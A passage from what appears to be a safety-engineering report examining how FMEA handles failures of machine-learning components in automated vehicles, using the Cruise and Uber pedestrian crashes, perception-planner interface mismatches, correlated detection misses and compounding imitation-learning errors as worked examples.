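The taxi stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later it set off again to pull over, with the woman underneath, and dragged her about six metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour. Remote staff connected to the taxi while it was already moving. It slowed down and stopped because the woman's legs made a wheel slip. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 30 metres.

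The taxi pulled over because of perception errors. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade magazine, reported that Exponent found errors in the taxi's estimates of the woman's location, its own location, and the part of the vehicle that had hit her. The collision detection system registered a side impact, although the front bumper had struck her. The Autopian, a car news site, quotes Exponent's explanation that only her raised leg was in view of the relevant lidar sensors just before the impact. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them as part of a person. The taxi also failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business's *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

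The pullover was a designed response. In its recall report to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise explained that its vehicles would pull out of traffic after many collisions and stay put after others, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The taxi followed its rules for a side impact. The designers had also let it move without waiting for a person to look at the scene. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking traffic could have encouraged this choice, though the reports do not establish that it did.

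Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, which Koopman takes as a reason to look for functional insufficiencies. NHTSA, however, said the recall of 950 vehicles concerned a defect in Cruise's software, and Cruise said a vehicle with the updated software would have remained stationary. Whether an analyst recorded the same behaviour as a failure on a worksheet would therefore have depended on whose requirement they used.

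### Whether a row could have caught it

The misclassified impact is easy to record in an FMEA worksheet. The collision detection system's function is to report which part of the vehicle was hit, and negating that function gives the failure mode "frontal impact reported as side impact", which a competent team could have written down before the crash.

The effect column is harder to fill in. Under the single-failure assumption, the tracker is working and is detecting a pedestrian close by. The analyst would naturally write that the taxi pulls over when it should have stayed where it was, which sounds like a minor problem. In the crash, the software had also lost track of the woman, so to write "drags a person", the analyst would have had to suppose that two errors occurred together.

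The scoring could also have given the row a low priority. Koopman recounts that Cruise staff used words such as "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" when they discussed tracking the pedestrian through this collision. A team that thought this way would give the row an occurrence score of 1. Even with the worst scores for severity and detection, the product would be 10 × 1 × 10 = 100, the same as for the shuttle's phantom object that makes passengers fall. Ranking by severity alone would have put the row at the top.

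A row for the pullover might have done better. Negating the function gives, among other failure modes, "pulls over when it should stay put", which should lead an analyst to ask when moving would be dangerous. To answer, the analyst need only realise that a person may be under a vehicle after a collision, not foresee a Nissan throwing a pedestrian across a lane. Koopman recommends in similarly general terms that the vehicle should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone who may be underneath it.

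Fixing the perception error alone would have left the hazard in place. If a pedestrian really had walked into the side of the taxi and fallen in front of a rear wheel, the collision detection system would have correctly reported a side impact, and the taxi could still have pulled over on top of her.

Quinn Emanuel and Exponent both excluded safety engineering practices from their reviews, so their reports do not establish whether Cruise had analysed the pullover in this way.

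### Whether a wrong design counts as a failure

A defender of FMEA can reply that if every part worked as designed, the design was wrong. A design FMEA is meant to find such errors, so it should have a row for the shuttle's planner with the failure mode "drives too fast past a place where someone may be hidden". On this view, the table of "no failure" entries shows that the team wrote poor requirements.

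Any hazard of this kind can go into a worksheet once somebody has described it. ISO similarly notes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but adds that they need different measures from those in ISO 26262. IEE's engineers treated the interactions they saw as problems to fix in the integration component, which could have had its own worksheet row.

More importantly, the procedure would lead the team to the row before the accident only if they added a new function, such as "be able to stop for a person who steps out from behind an obstacle". The planner's existing function is to keep one metre from every tracked object or request a full stop. Negating it gives a path that is too close, a path that comes too late, a missing stop and an unnecessary stop. All of these concern objects that are already tracked, and the hidden child is not one of them.

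To add that function, the analyst must know beforehand that vans can hide children and that the detectors will report nothing until a child is in view. The analyst must also decide that the shuttle should slow down for people it cannot see. Learner drivers are taught most of this in their first few lessons, so it would be fair to blame the shuttle's team for missing it. A checklist of common road situations would probably have been enough to identify the hazard.

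IEE's engineers are harder to blame. They knew their four features well, had already written rules for the conflicts they could think of, and saw how to repair the four failures after watching them happen. They had not known about particular combinations of speed, distance and fog. The study did not include an FMEA, so it cannot show that one would have missed the same failures, but an FMEA would have relied on the same engineers to think of those combinations.

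VDA reports a similar weakness in industry, where existing risk analyses may miss risks because the team has not identified an operating condition or an interface. Its guidance treats the ISO 21448 analysis as a separate method from FMEA.

Learned functions make this knowledge harder to obtain. An analyst can read the planner's rules and ask which situations they leave out. Nobody wrote rules for the camera detector, so the team has to discover its triggering conditions by testing. If a model's developers never specified what its output guarantees, the people who connect it to other parts have even less information to work from.

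## Mismatched assumptions between a model and the parts that use its output

An engineer who connects the shuttle's camera detector to its planner needs to know how large the detector's position errors can be. The detector's developers may only know the average error. If nobody notices the difference, both teams can meet their own requirements and the shuttle can still hit someone.

Computer scientists describe such a connection as a contract between a producer, which delivers an output, and a consumer, which uses it. The producer has a guarantee about its output, and the consumer works properly only if some assumption about that output holds. The connection is sound if every output the guarantee allows satisfies the assumption. For example, the connection is sound if the lidar detector guarantees positions within 10 centimetres and the tracker needs them within 30. If the figures are reversed,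 an error of 20 centimetres meets the detector's guarantee but violates the tracker's assumption.

### Why ML components rarely offer a usable guarantee

In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) contrast ML components with tax software. A tax program might have separate components to compute income, compute deductions and print the return. Each component's output is either right or wrong for its input. The return is right if all three components are, and an engineer can trace a wrong return to the faulty component by checking each component's output against its input.

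Developers use machine learning to caption photographs because nobody has a rule that decides whether a caption is correct. They measure how well a model does on a set of examples and expect some of its outputs to be wrong. Kästner and colleagues argue that accuracy measured this way does not compose as correctness does.

Suppose two components in a chain are each right 95 per cent of the time, and an error in either one makes the result wrong. The chain is right 95 per cent of the time if both err on the same inputs, and 90 per cent if they never err on the same input. This range holds only if the second component is as accurate on the first one's real output as it was on its own test data.

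Ordinary software is easier to specify than a machine-learning model, but the difference is one of degree. Kästner and colleagues acknowledge that most software has only informal specifications, or no written ones, but its engineers can usually write a specification when a dispute arises.

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a review of the assumptions behind proofs about computer-controlled physical systems, suggests that many of these proofs depend on an unstated assumption that sensing is accurate. Assumptions about neural networks were rare, and most concerned how developers had trained the networks.

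### An average read as a limit

Suppose that the camera detector is required to place pedestrians within 20 centimetres of their true position on average. The planner uses only the camera's positions and keeps one metre from every pedestrian. Its designers chose that margin assuming that no position would be off by more than 60 centimetres, which would leave a real gap of at least 40 centimetres.

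In the test drives, 95 per cent of pedestrians are in full view, and the detector's estimates of their positions are off by 0.10 metres on average. The other 5 per cent are partly hidden behind parked cars. The detector estimates their distance from only the head and shoulders, and it places them 1.2 metres too far away. The average error over all pedestrians is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 1.20 = 0.155 metres, so the detector passes.

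The shuttle then comes to a bend, where a woman is standing straight ahead, half hidden by a car. The planner computes a curve that passes one metre from her reported position. She is 1.2 metres nearer than reported, so the curve runs through where she is standing. Unless the camera gets a better view of her in time, the shuttle will hit her.

Even a much better test result would not have closed the gap, because a low average error does not limit individual errors. If one position in five were a metre out and the rest were exact, the average error would be only 20 centimetres.

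The team could ask for a maximum error of 60 centimetres, but the developers cannot promise that for images the detector has never processed. Widening the planner's margin to 1.6 metres would make the shuttle stop repeatedly on narrow roads. Recent research offers two other options.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines a perception contract as a map from each true state of the system to a set of outputs that includes whatever the perception module might produce there. The contract need only hold in part of the environment. For the shuttle, it might require reported positions to be within 60 centimetres of the true ones for pedestrians in full view, and the planner would have to slow down near parked cars, which can hide pedestrians. Researchers have built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing, and have used them to prove, for instance,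 that a car stays in its lane. The proof depends on the real detector satisfying the contract, and data from test drives can support that only for conditions like those in the drives.

The other option is for the detector to output a set of possible positions instead of one. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) use a statistical method called conformal prediction to make this set contain the true state with a probability the user chooses. Their system then rules out actions that would be unsafe given the set. They tried it on software that guides aircraft along taxiways.

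A planner can use such a guarantee, but standard conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average, over cases like those used to calibrate it. A 99 per cent guarantee could hold for the shuttle even if the prediction sets were right for every pedestrian in full view but for only 80 per cent of the half-hidden ones. The planner's designers could then again mistake an average for a limit.

### Scores, filters and labels

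Object detectors usually give each object a score between 0 and 1, which is easy to mistake for a probability. Suppose the shuttle's planner treats the score as a probability and brakes for anything with at least a 5 per cent chance of being a person. If the detector gives a faint shape a score of 0.03, the shuttle drives on, even though 12 per cent of the shapes with that score in the recorded drives were people. The scores rank likelier shapes above less likely ones, which may be all the detector's developers needed for their tests. Engineers can calibrate the scores to match observed frequencies, but scores calibrated on daytime drives may be wrong at night.

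Another common assumption is that errors are independent. The shuttle's worksheet lists exhaust vapour as a cause of false objects in the lidar detector's output, and lists the tracker's requirement of three detections in a row as a safeguard. If false objects appeared at random in 1 per cent of frames, three in a row would happen about once in a million frames, or once in 28 hours of driving. But a cloud of vapour that hangs in the air for half a second produces five in a row, so the safeguard fails against the cause it is listed for.

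Designers can assume a bound on errors instead of assuming that errors are independent. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* describes a safety proof that holds only if every sequence of measurements of a given length has no more than a fixed number missing. Because that assumption is explicit, an engineer can compare it with the sensor's record.

Two teams can also give the same label different meanings. Suppose the annotators of the camera detector's training images labelled electric scooter riders as pedestrians. The planner's designers assumed that a pedestrian moves at no more than 2.5 metres per second, so the planner allows for 5 metres of movement in the next two seconds. A rider at 6 metres per second covers 12 metres in that time. The detector has labelled the rider as it was trained to, and the planner has left enough room for someone on foot, but not for the rider.

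### A new model behind the same interface

Developers can replace a model without changing anything that the consumer's developers would notice. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026), a study of a platform in commercial use, reports that teams there switch to another provider's model by changing a configuration setting. The new model accepts the same inputs and returns the same type of output, but it makes different errors.

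Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) found in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* that a better model can make the whole system worse. They studied a system that captioned photographs in three steps. A visual detector listed words for the things in the picture, a language model without access to the picture wrote 500 possible captions from those words, and a ranker chose one. For 1,000 images, the researchers paid online workers to correct the output of one component at a time, fed the corrections back into the system, and had workers judge the final captions.

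| Output that workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Visual detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Visual detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities didn't help, whether or not the objects were also correct. Results dropped by only about one percentage point, which may be noise, but individual images show how a correction could do damage. The system captioned one photograph "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", although there was no computer. When the word list was corrected, with "glasses" scored as highly as "teddy", the new caption included a person wearing glasses who was not in the picture. The language model evidently assigned a higher probability to a person wearing glasses than to a bear wearing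 them. The system's designers had expected improvements to the visual detector to matter most, but improving the ranker offered more.

Retraining the part that uses a model's output does not always solve the problem. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied a system that estimates distances from a pair of cameras and passes them to separate models that detect cars and pedestrians. They trained a new distance model, which cut the average error on the distance test from 1.28 to 1.21, and then retrained the detectors on its output. Both car detectors still got worse, with scores falling from 39.91 to 38.75 and from 33.64 to 32.78. The new distance model was more accurate close to the cameras but less accurate far away, where most of the cars were.

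The pedestrian results had a different explanation. One pedestrian detector's score fell from 34.42 to 27.64, even though the test included only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the distance estimates had improved. Wu and colleagues suspected that noisy examples of distant pedestrians had harmed the detector's training. When they retrained it on nearby pedestrians alone, the better distance model raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20.

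They identify three ways a better producer can hurt a retrained consumer. The new output may lack information that the consumer needs, the consumer may be too simple a model to use the output well, or the consumer may have too few training examples to learn how.

The user of a model's output can also be a person. An operator who has learned that a detector is reliable with cyclists may stop checking them, and then miss the errors of a new version that is better overall but worse with cyclists. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) found that, on three high-stakes classification tasks, standard training methods did not produce updates compatible with users' earlier experience of a model. Penalising new errors during retraining made updates more compatible, and developers could choose how much accuracy to trade for this.

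The problem persists in systems built around language models, many of which include a retriever that finds passages for the model to answer from. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced BM25, an older method based on matching words, with each of three learned retrievers. They tested each one on three collections of questions with five settings for the number of passages, making 45 comparisons.

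In every comparison, the new retriever found a relevant passage for more questions than BM25 did, but it also failed on some questions where BM25 had succeeded. When the system retrieved only one passage, these losses ranged from 8.6 to 37.5 per cent of BM25's successes. Merging the old and new rankings reduced the losses but usually reduced the gains too.

Those losses did less harm than one might expect. Irankhah and Arif gave the passages for one collection to a language model. The model's answer went from right to wrong on 24 of the 143 questions that one new retriever had lost. On the other 119, it had already been wrong with BM25's passages. The check covered only one fairly small model and one collection, but it illustrates that a broken assumption at an interface does not always make the system fail.

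### Why the worksheet misses these mismatches

An analyst who checked each part against its own requirement would find no failure that put the partly hidden woman in danger, just as in the case of the child behind the van.

A thorough worksheet would include a row for "wrong position" under the camera detector, with "shuttle passes too close" as the effect. The analyst would still have to decide how wrong a position must be to count as a failure. The failure would look rare if the threshold came from the detector's own requirement, which the detector meets, but it would occur for one pedestrian in twenty if the threshold came from the planner's assumption. FMEA allows either threshold, but an analyst filling in the detector's row works from the detector's documents.

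The planner's assumption may not be in any document. For *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems*, Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya (2021) interviewed 20 practitioners about problems caused by wrong assumptions that colleagues could have corrected. The interviews produced 140 examples, which the researchers traced to 232 pieces of information that people had not shared.

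The trained model accounted for 36 per cent of those omissions, more than any other part of the system. Among these, the most common were test cases and specifications, at 17 per cent each. Limitations and design decisions made up 14 per cent, as did the information a colleague would need to interpret the model's output. One software engineer said they had never managed to get the data scientists to provide a description of the components, their specifications or reasonable tests for them.

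Lewis and colleagues then ran a survey that drew 31 responses. All ten software engineers said it was important or very important to share a model's limitations and how to interpret its output, and eight said the same of its evaluation results. The sample was small and came from the researchers' own contacts, but the engineers' answers fit the shuttle example, in which the planner's designers need to know when the positions go wrong more than they need the average.

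### Whether reviewing the interfaces is enough

If the two teams had compared their figures, someone would probably have noticed within minutes that one was an average and the other a maximum. Analysts can also add worksheet rows for interfaces. Kästner and colleagues report that engineers commonly inspect components in pairs and often find possible conflicts that way, even without formal specifications. Sharing information would have prevented all 140 of the Software Engineering Institute's example problems.

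That last point is weaker than it looks, because Lewis and colleagues excluded any problem that sharing information could not have solved. Their study shows that reviews would prevent many mismatches, but not what share of all mismatches they would prevent.

A review also needs a statement of the assumptions on each side so that it can compare them. Someone chose the shuttle planner's margin for a reason, but the caption writer's preference for people in glasses came from training, so its developers could not have raised it in a review. Researchers found the pedestrian detector's sensitivity to noise in distant examples only when they changed the training data and ran the system again.

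*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested language models on 60 plausible requirements across three tasks, leaving some out of the ordinary-language instructions. The models often met the missing requirements anyway, but inconsistently, and their performance on these requirements was more likely to get worse when the model changed. But putting every requirement into one set of instructions lowered performance, because the models had trouble following long and complex instructions.

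Reviews also go out of date, because the next version of the camera detector may be wrong about different pedestrians than the version the team reviewed. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) treats each upgrade of an AI component as something to check again, with a sandbox trial, a period of running the new version alongside the old one, monitoring after release, and a way to return to the old one.

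Kästner and colleagues trust system design more than inspection, because even weak specifications are hard to write for ML components. Designers can limit what components pass to one another and set a safe default for conflicts, such as always using the lowest speed that any component outputs. The shuttle's planner could use whichever detected position is nearer to the shuttle. That would protect the half-hidden woman if the lidar detector had placed her correctly, but the shuttle would sometimes stop unnecessarily.

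Developers can also remove an interface by training one model to do the whole job, as some did for captions. This would prevent positions from being misread, but it would also leave analysts with no positions to check.

The shuttle's team can test more directly by running the detector and planner together on the recorded drives and measuring the gap between each planned path and the pedestrians people marked by hand. With one pedestrian in twenty half hidden, the 1.2-metre error would soon show up. The team could repeat the test for every new version of the detector, but a mismatch that affects one pedestrian in a hundred thousand would probably not appear in the recordings.

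## Errors that persist over time and feed back into the system's inputs

A miss rate can hide a few long gaps, just as an average error can hide a few large errors. Suppose the shuttle's camera detector misses a pedestrian in 1 per cent of the frames in which she is in view. If the misses are scattered, the tracker estimates her position during each gap and the shuttle drives normally. If they are consecutive, the shuttle may go a second or more without any camera detection of her. A single "missed object" row has to cover both cases, as with the phantom objects on a foggy morning.

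### One missed frame or ten in a row

The detector processes ten frames a second, so ten consecutive missed frames leave a one-second gap. If misses are independent, the probability of missing all of ten given frames is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is too low for such a gap to be expected in any shuttle's lifetime.

Misses tend to come in runs, however, as the lidar detector's false objects did in exhaust vapour. Suppose that after a miss, the detector has a 90 per cent chance of missing the next frame. The first miss has a probability of 0.01 and each of the other nine has a probability of 0.9, so the probability of missing all ten frames is 0.01 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.0039, or about 0.4 per cent. The overall miss rate is still 1 per cent if a miss follows about one in every thousand detections.

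| | Independent misses | After a miss, a 90% chance of another |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frames missed | 1% | 1% |
| Average length of a run of misses | 1 frame | 10 frames |
| Chance of missing all of ten given frames | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.4% |
| Gaps of a second or more, per hour with a pedestrian in view | None | About 14 |

A test that counts missed frames gives both detectors the same score. The shuttle team's three-frame rule is better, but it still treats gaps of three and thirty frames as the same failure. At 18 kilometres per hour, the shuttle covers 1.5 metres in the shorter gap and 15 metres in the longer one.

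*Failing to Learn* (2017) reported that detectors often miss an object in some frames of a series even when little has moved, and used a tracker to fill the gaps. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) gave each tracked object a hidden state, "detectable" or not, that tends to stay the same from one frame to the next. It presented this as the first known probabilistic tracker to allow for correlated detection failures.

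In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) measured how much the length of a gap in detection matters. They connected Apollo, an open-source driving program, to a simulator, replaced its perception software with a list of the objects actually present, and deleted some objects from the list. A two-state model like the one above controlled how often an object disappeared and for how long. The simulated car followed another vehicle to a red light at one of three speeds, and they ran each setting at least 30 times.

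Detecting the vehicle in more frames reduced collisions until the detection rate reached about 75 per cent, and made no difference after that. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if each gap was short.

In a second scenario, based on a real crash, a pedestrian crossed the road in front of the car. This time the software detected her perfectly in every frame, but the researchers made it sometimes treat her as a new object. As the chance of this approached one half per frame, the software could no longer estimate her speed, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path and did not brake. Frequent, short interruptions were dangerous here, although they had been easier to handle when the car was following a vehicle. The researchers invented the error patterns and tested only one driving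 program, so the 75 per cent figure may not hold elsewhere.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs second by second what the system did.

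| Seconds before impact | What the system did | Design rule behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman and classed her as a vehicle | Class every object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other" |
| 5.2 | Lidar classed her as "other"; the system predicted that she would stay still | Discard an object's earlier positions when its class changes; treat "other" objects as stationary |
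| 4.2 to 2.7 | Her class alternated between vehicle and "other", and her predicted path between standing still and driving along the next lane | As above; assume that a vehicle in a lane follows that lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Lidar classed her as a bicycle, at first stationary and then riding along the next lane | Assume that a bicycle in a lane may move with the traffic |
| 1.5 | Lidar classed her as "other" again, partly in the SUV's lane; the system planned to steer around her | Plan a path around a stationary object |
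| 1.2 | Lidar classed her as a bicycle directly ahead; there was no longer room to steer around her | In an emergency, hold back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Brake at the permitted maximum only if that would avoid the collision |
| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel | Rely on the operator in an emergency |

The SUV was travelling at about 71 kilometres per hour when it detected her and 63 when it hit her. It covered about 87 metres in the 4.4 seconds between detecting her and recognising an emergency, which left roughly 22 metres. It would have needed about 27 metres to stop at 7 metres per second squared, the hardest braking Uber allowed the system.

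The NTSB found that the driving system reported no sensor or system failure. As in the Cruise crash, the software followed its design. The system tracked the pedestrian until the impact, so a test that only checked whether it detected an object would have given it a nearly perfect score. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which links perception errors to vehicle failures, treats a wrong speed or distance estimate like a missed object if the error makes a dangerous situation appear safe.

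Each change of class did little damage by itself. After two of the changes, the system collected enough new positions within 0.3 seconds to predict movement again. But it never kept one class long enough to build up a history of a person steadily crossing the road. It also assumed, whenever it predicted movement, that she would follow the lane. The software could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying someone as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

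Uber delayed emergency braking by one second because it was worried that false alarms might make the SUV brake hard unnecessarily. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber expected her to watch the road and intervene, but her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road, and listed Uber's risk assessment and its oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond.

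The Volvo had its own automatic braking system that could detect pedestrians, but Uber's design switched it off whenever the automated driving system was on. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands. Volvo's simulations, which favoured its product by assuming ideal sensors, found that this system would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 16 kilometres per hour in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, replicated the crash on a test track with a standard Volvo and a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

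After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its class changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the braking delay and kept Volvo's system switched on. In Uber's own simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

### When a model's errors change its inputs

The Uber SUV barely changed its speed or course before the impact, so its errors had little effect on what its sensors recorded next. In other situations, a vehicle's response to one input largely determines the next input. Engineers call this a closed loop.

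Suppose the shuttle's team replaces the planner with an ML component trained on recordings of human drivers. Training a model to copy an expert is called imitation learning. The recordings nearly always show the road from the middle of the lane. If the new planner steers slightly too far left, the next image comes from a position with few examples in the training data. The planner is more likely to make another mistake there, which may take the shuttle to an even less familiar position.

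*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on the damage, which Ross and Bagnell had already proved. Let *ε* be the share of decisions that the model gets wrong in the situations the expert meets, and let *T* be the number of decisions in a drive. If the loss from each decision is at most 1, the model's expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most *T*²*ε*. The bound grows with the square of *T* because a longer drive has both more chances for a first mistake and more time afterwards to make others.

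*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains this with a simple calculation. The probability that the first mistake comes at decision *t* is *ε*(1 − *ε*)ᵗ⁻¹. If the model is completely lost from then on, it gets that decision and every later one wrong, which makes *T* − *t* + 1 mistakes. Suppose the shuttle's learned planner makes ten decisions a second and gets one in a thousand wrong in familiar situations:

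| Length of drive | Expected mistakes if the shuttle always recovers at once | Expected mistakes if it never recovers | Bound *T*²*ε* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds (100 decisions) | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 20 seconds (200 decisions) | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |

Doubling the length of the drive doubles the mistakes in the first case and nearly quadruples them in the second.

The bound describes a worst case. After 100 seconds it reaches 1,000, the number of decisions the planner has made, so from then on it no longer rules out every decision being wrong. Real drives usually go much better, because a vehicle that has drifted a little can steer back. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost grows only in proportion to *T* if an expert could recover from any of the model's mistakes at little extra cost and the model's error rate is low in the situations it reaches by its own driving.

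The training method DAgger aims for a low error rate in the situations the model itself reaches. The model drives, an expert labels each situation with the correct action, and the developers add these examples to the training data, retrain the model and repeat. This cannot help when a mistake is irreversible, as when a shuttle slides into a ditch that even a perfect driver could not get it out of. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, in the worst case, no algorithm can prevent total error from growing with the square of *T*, the number of steps, even if it can consult the expert as it goes.

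### Tests on recorded frames and tests in a closed loop

In an open-loop test of a driving model, developers give the model recorded frames and compare its plan for each with what the human driver did, or score the plan against safety rules. The model's output does not affect the next frame. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, usually in a simulator, and each new frame depends on where it has gone. Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeat, but the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that they cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or the ability to recover.

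Researchers have questioned open-loop tests for several years. *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) cites an early warning by Codevilla and colleagues that offline results may not explain how well a model drives. In a 2023 competition, the method with the best open-loop score drove poorly in closed loop. Around the same time, Li and colleagues matched the best open-loop results on a widely used dataset with a simple network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road or anyone on it.

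*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published open-loop and closed-loop scores. For seven methods, it reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance from the human's path and closed-loop driving score, where −1 would mean that methods closer to the human's path always scored better. However, the scores printed in the paper give a correlation of about −0.14, and seven methods are too few to distinguish either figure from zero.

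Newer open-loop tests match closed-loop results more closely. NAVSIM scores a four-second plan on collisions, staying on the road, progress and other criteria. For eight methods, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM and closed-loop scores. The correlation with closed-loop performance was 0.83 for progress alone and 0.45 for avoiding collisions. The method with the best collision score came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop, because the closed-loop test penalises slow driving. Part of the difference between the tests therefore comes from how they score driving.

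An average over many kinds of driving can also leave out the manoeuvres in which errors build up. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested turns separately, using 269 from three simulators that reconstruct scenes from real drives. On recorded frames, four leading models produced successful plans for 86 to 95 per cent of turns under a strict rule. In closed loop, under a more lenient rule, the same models completed 9 to 68 per cent, depending on the model and the simulator. Six models averaged 36 per cent. The recorded human drives passed on 88 to 100 per cent of turns.

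In one study, when a model planned from a human driver's positions inside a junction, its plan strayed more than a metre from the human path in 2 to 3 per cent of frames. When the model was driving and planned from the positions it had reached itself, the figure was 12 per cent. Small errors on straight roads did less harm because most models steered back.

Gao and colleagues then turned the car by four degrees at the entrance to junctions that three models normally handled. Turning it towards the inside of the turn was worse for two models, and turning it towards the outside was worse for the third. In its worse direction, each model failed between about a fifth and a third of the turns. Moving the car sideways by five centimetres caused only one failure in 176 runs. They also took 71 failed turns and corrected each plan by the car's heading error, which rescued 36 of them. The same corrections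 in random directions rescued three.

DAgger was also tried on an openpilot model, a lane-keeping system that was not meant for turning at junctions. Training on human drives raised its pass rate in one simulator from 19 to 51 per cent, and training in closed loop raised it to 76 per cent. Leaving out the examples from the model's own driving lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 percentage points on each of the three simulators. Deliberately pushing the car off course and teaching it to return made it better at recovering from such pushes, but not at ordinary turns.

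Compounding errors explain only part of the gap between open-loop and closed-loop tests. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that open-loop scores often penalise a valid plan that differs from the human's, and that closed-loop results depend on the simulator and the controller that carries out the plan. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) adds that a plan can be close to the human path and still be hard for the controller to follow. Gao and colleagues found that a different controller halved the number of turns their model passed on one simulator.

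### How far "late" and "intermittent" rows can go

A defender of FMEA can reply that a failure mode can span more than one frame. The shuttle's team could replace "missed object" with separate rows for gaps of up to 0.2 seconds, gaps of 0.3 to 0.9 seconds, and longer gaps. With the correlated misses calculated above, an hour with a pedestrian in view would contain about 7, 15 and 14 such gaps respectively, so each row could have its own occurrence and severity scores.

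Teams can take these figures from recordings. *Following the Flow* (2026), a study of small-object detection, reports the longest run of missed detections for each object alongside the usual scores. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) asks testers to decide whether one missed frame in the middle of a track counts as a miss, since it may not affect the driving. It also describes an error that would affect the "late" row. If testers give the detector's output the timestamp of the sensor data, the test results leave out processing time.

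An FMEA row for intermittent failure might have prevented the crash in Tempe. An analyst could have listed "class keeps changing" as a failure mode of Uber's object classifier and traced its effects through the software. Uber's engineers had written the rules that came next, which were to discard the object's earlier positions and then treat an unknown object as stationary. The analyst could have followed these rules to find that the SUV would not brake for someone crossing the road. The company's operators regularly encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training covered it. At the time, Uber's automated driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan, so the crash is better evidence of poor risk assessment than of a limit of FMEA.

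Giving such rows a sound occurrence score is harder. *The missing link* (2021) constructs a safety case for a perception component, starting from a hazard that a sequence of errors creates. For example, repeated errors in an oncoming car's position can produce a wrong estimate of its speed and lead to a dangerous left turn. Because the component produces its errors one frame at a time, the safety case needs a "linking expression", a formula that bounds the probability of the sequence using the probabilities of single-frame errors. The formula can change with the driving conditions. For the shuttle, the chance of a one-second gap might be close to 10⁻²⁰ in clear weather and 0.4 per cent in low sun, even if the miss rate were 1 per cent in both.

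Safeguards that use several frames do not solve the problem either. *TRIM* (2026) tested a monitor that watches a detector's internal activity to catch its failures. When set to catch 95 per cent of failures, the monitor raised false alarms in 83 per cent of the cases where nothing was wrong using one frame, and in 77 per cent using eight. At either rate, a shuttle that slowed down at every alarm would travel slowly most of the time.

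Feedback creates a different difficulty because the effect of a failure can become its cause. Suppose the shuttle is approaching a crossing at the top of a short hill. The camera detects a pedestrian, the shuttle brakes, its nose dips, and the pedestrian's head and shoulders leave the top of the camera's view. The detector loses her, the shuttle releases its brakes, the nose rises, and the detector finds her again. A row for "intermittent detection" would normally list causes outside the shuttle, such as sun or spray. An analyst who noticed the loop could add "braking tilts the camera", but the worksheet does not show how many times the loop will repeat or how close the shuttle will be to the pedestrian when it stops.

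The turns that Gao and colleagues studied are harder still to analyse on paper. An FMEA row could list "heading wrong by four degrees" as a failure mode, but whether the car left the road depended on the turn, the model and the direction of the error. On 23 to 41 per cent of the turns in one simulator, most of the models passed from some starting positions and failed from others, although their approaches looked alike until the junction. An analyst could not fill in the effect column without running the model. Dynamic FMEA and other extensions add a model of behaviour over time to handle such cases.

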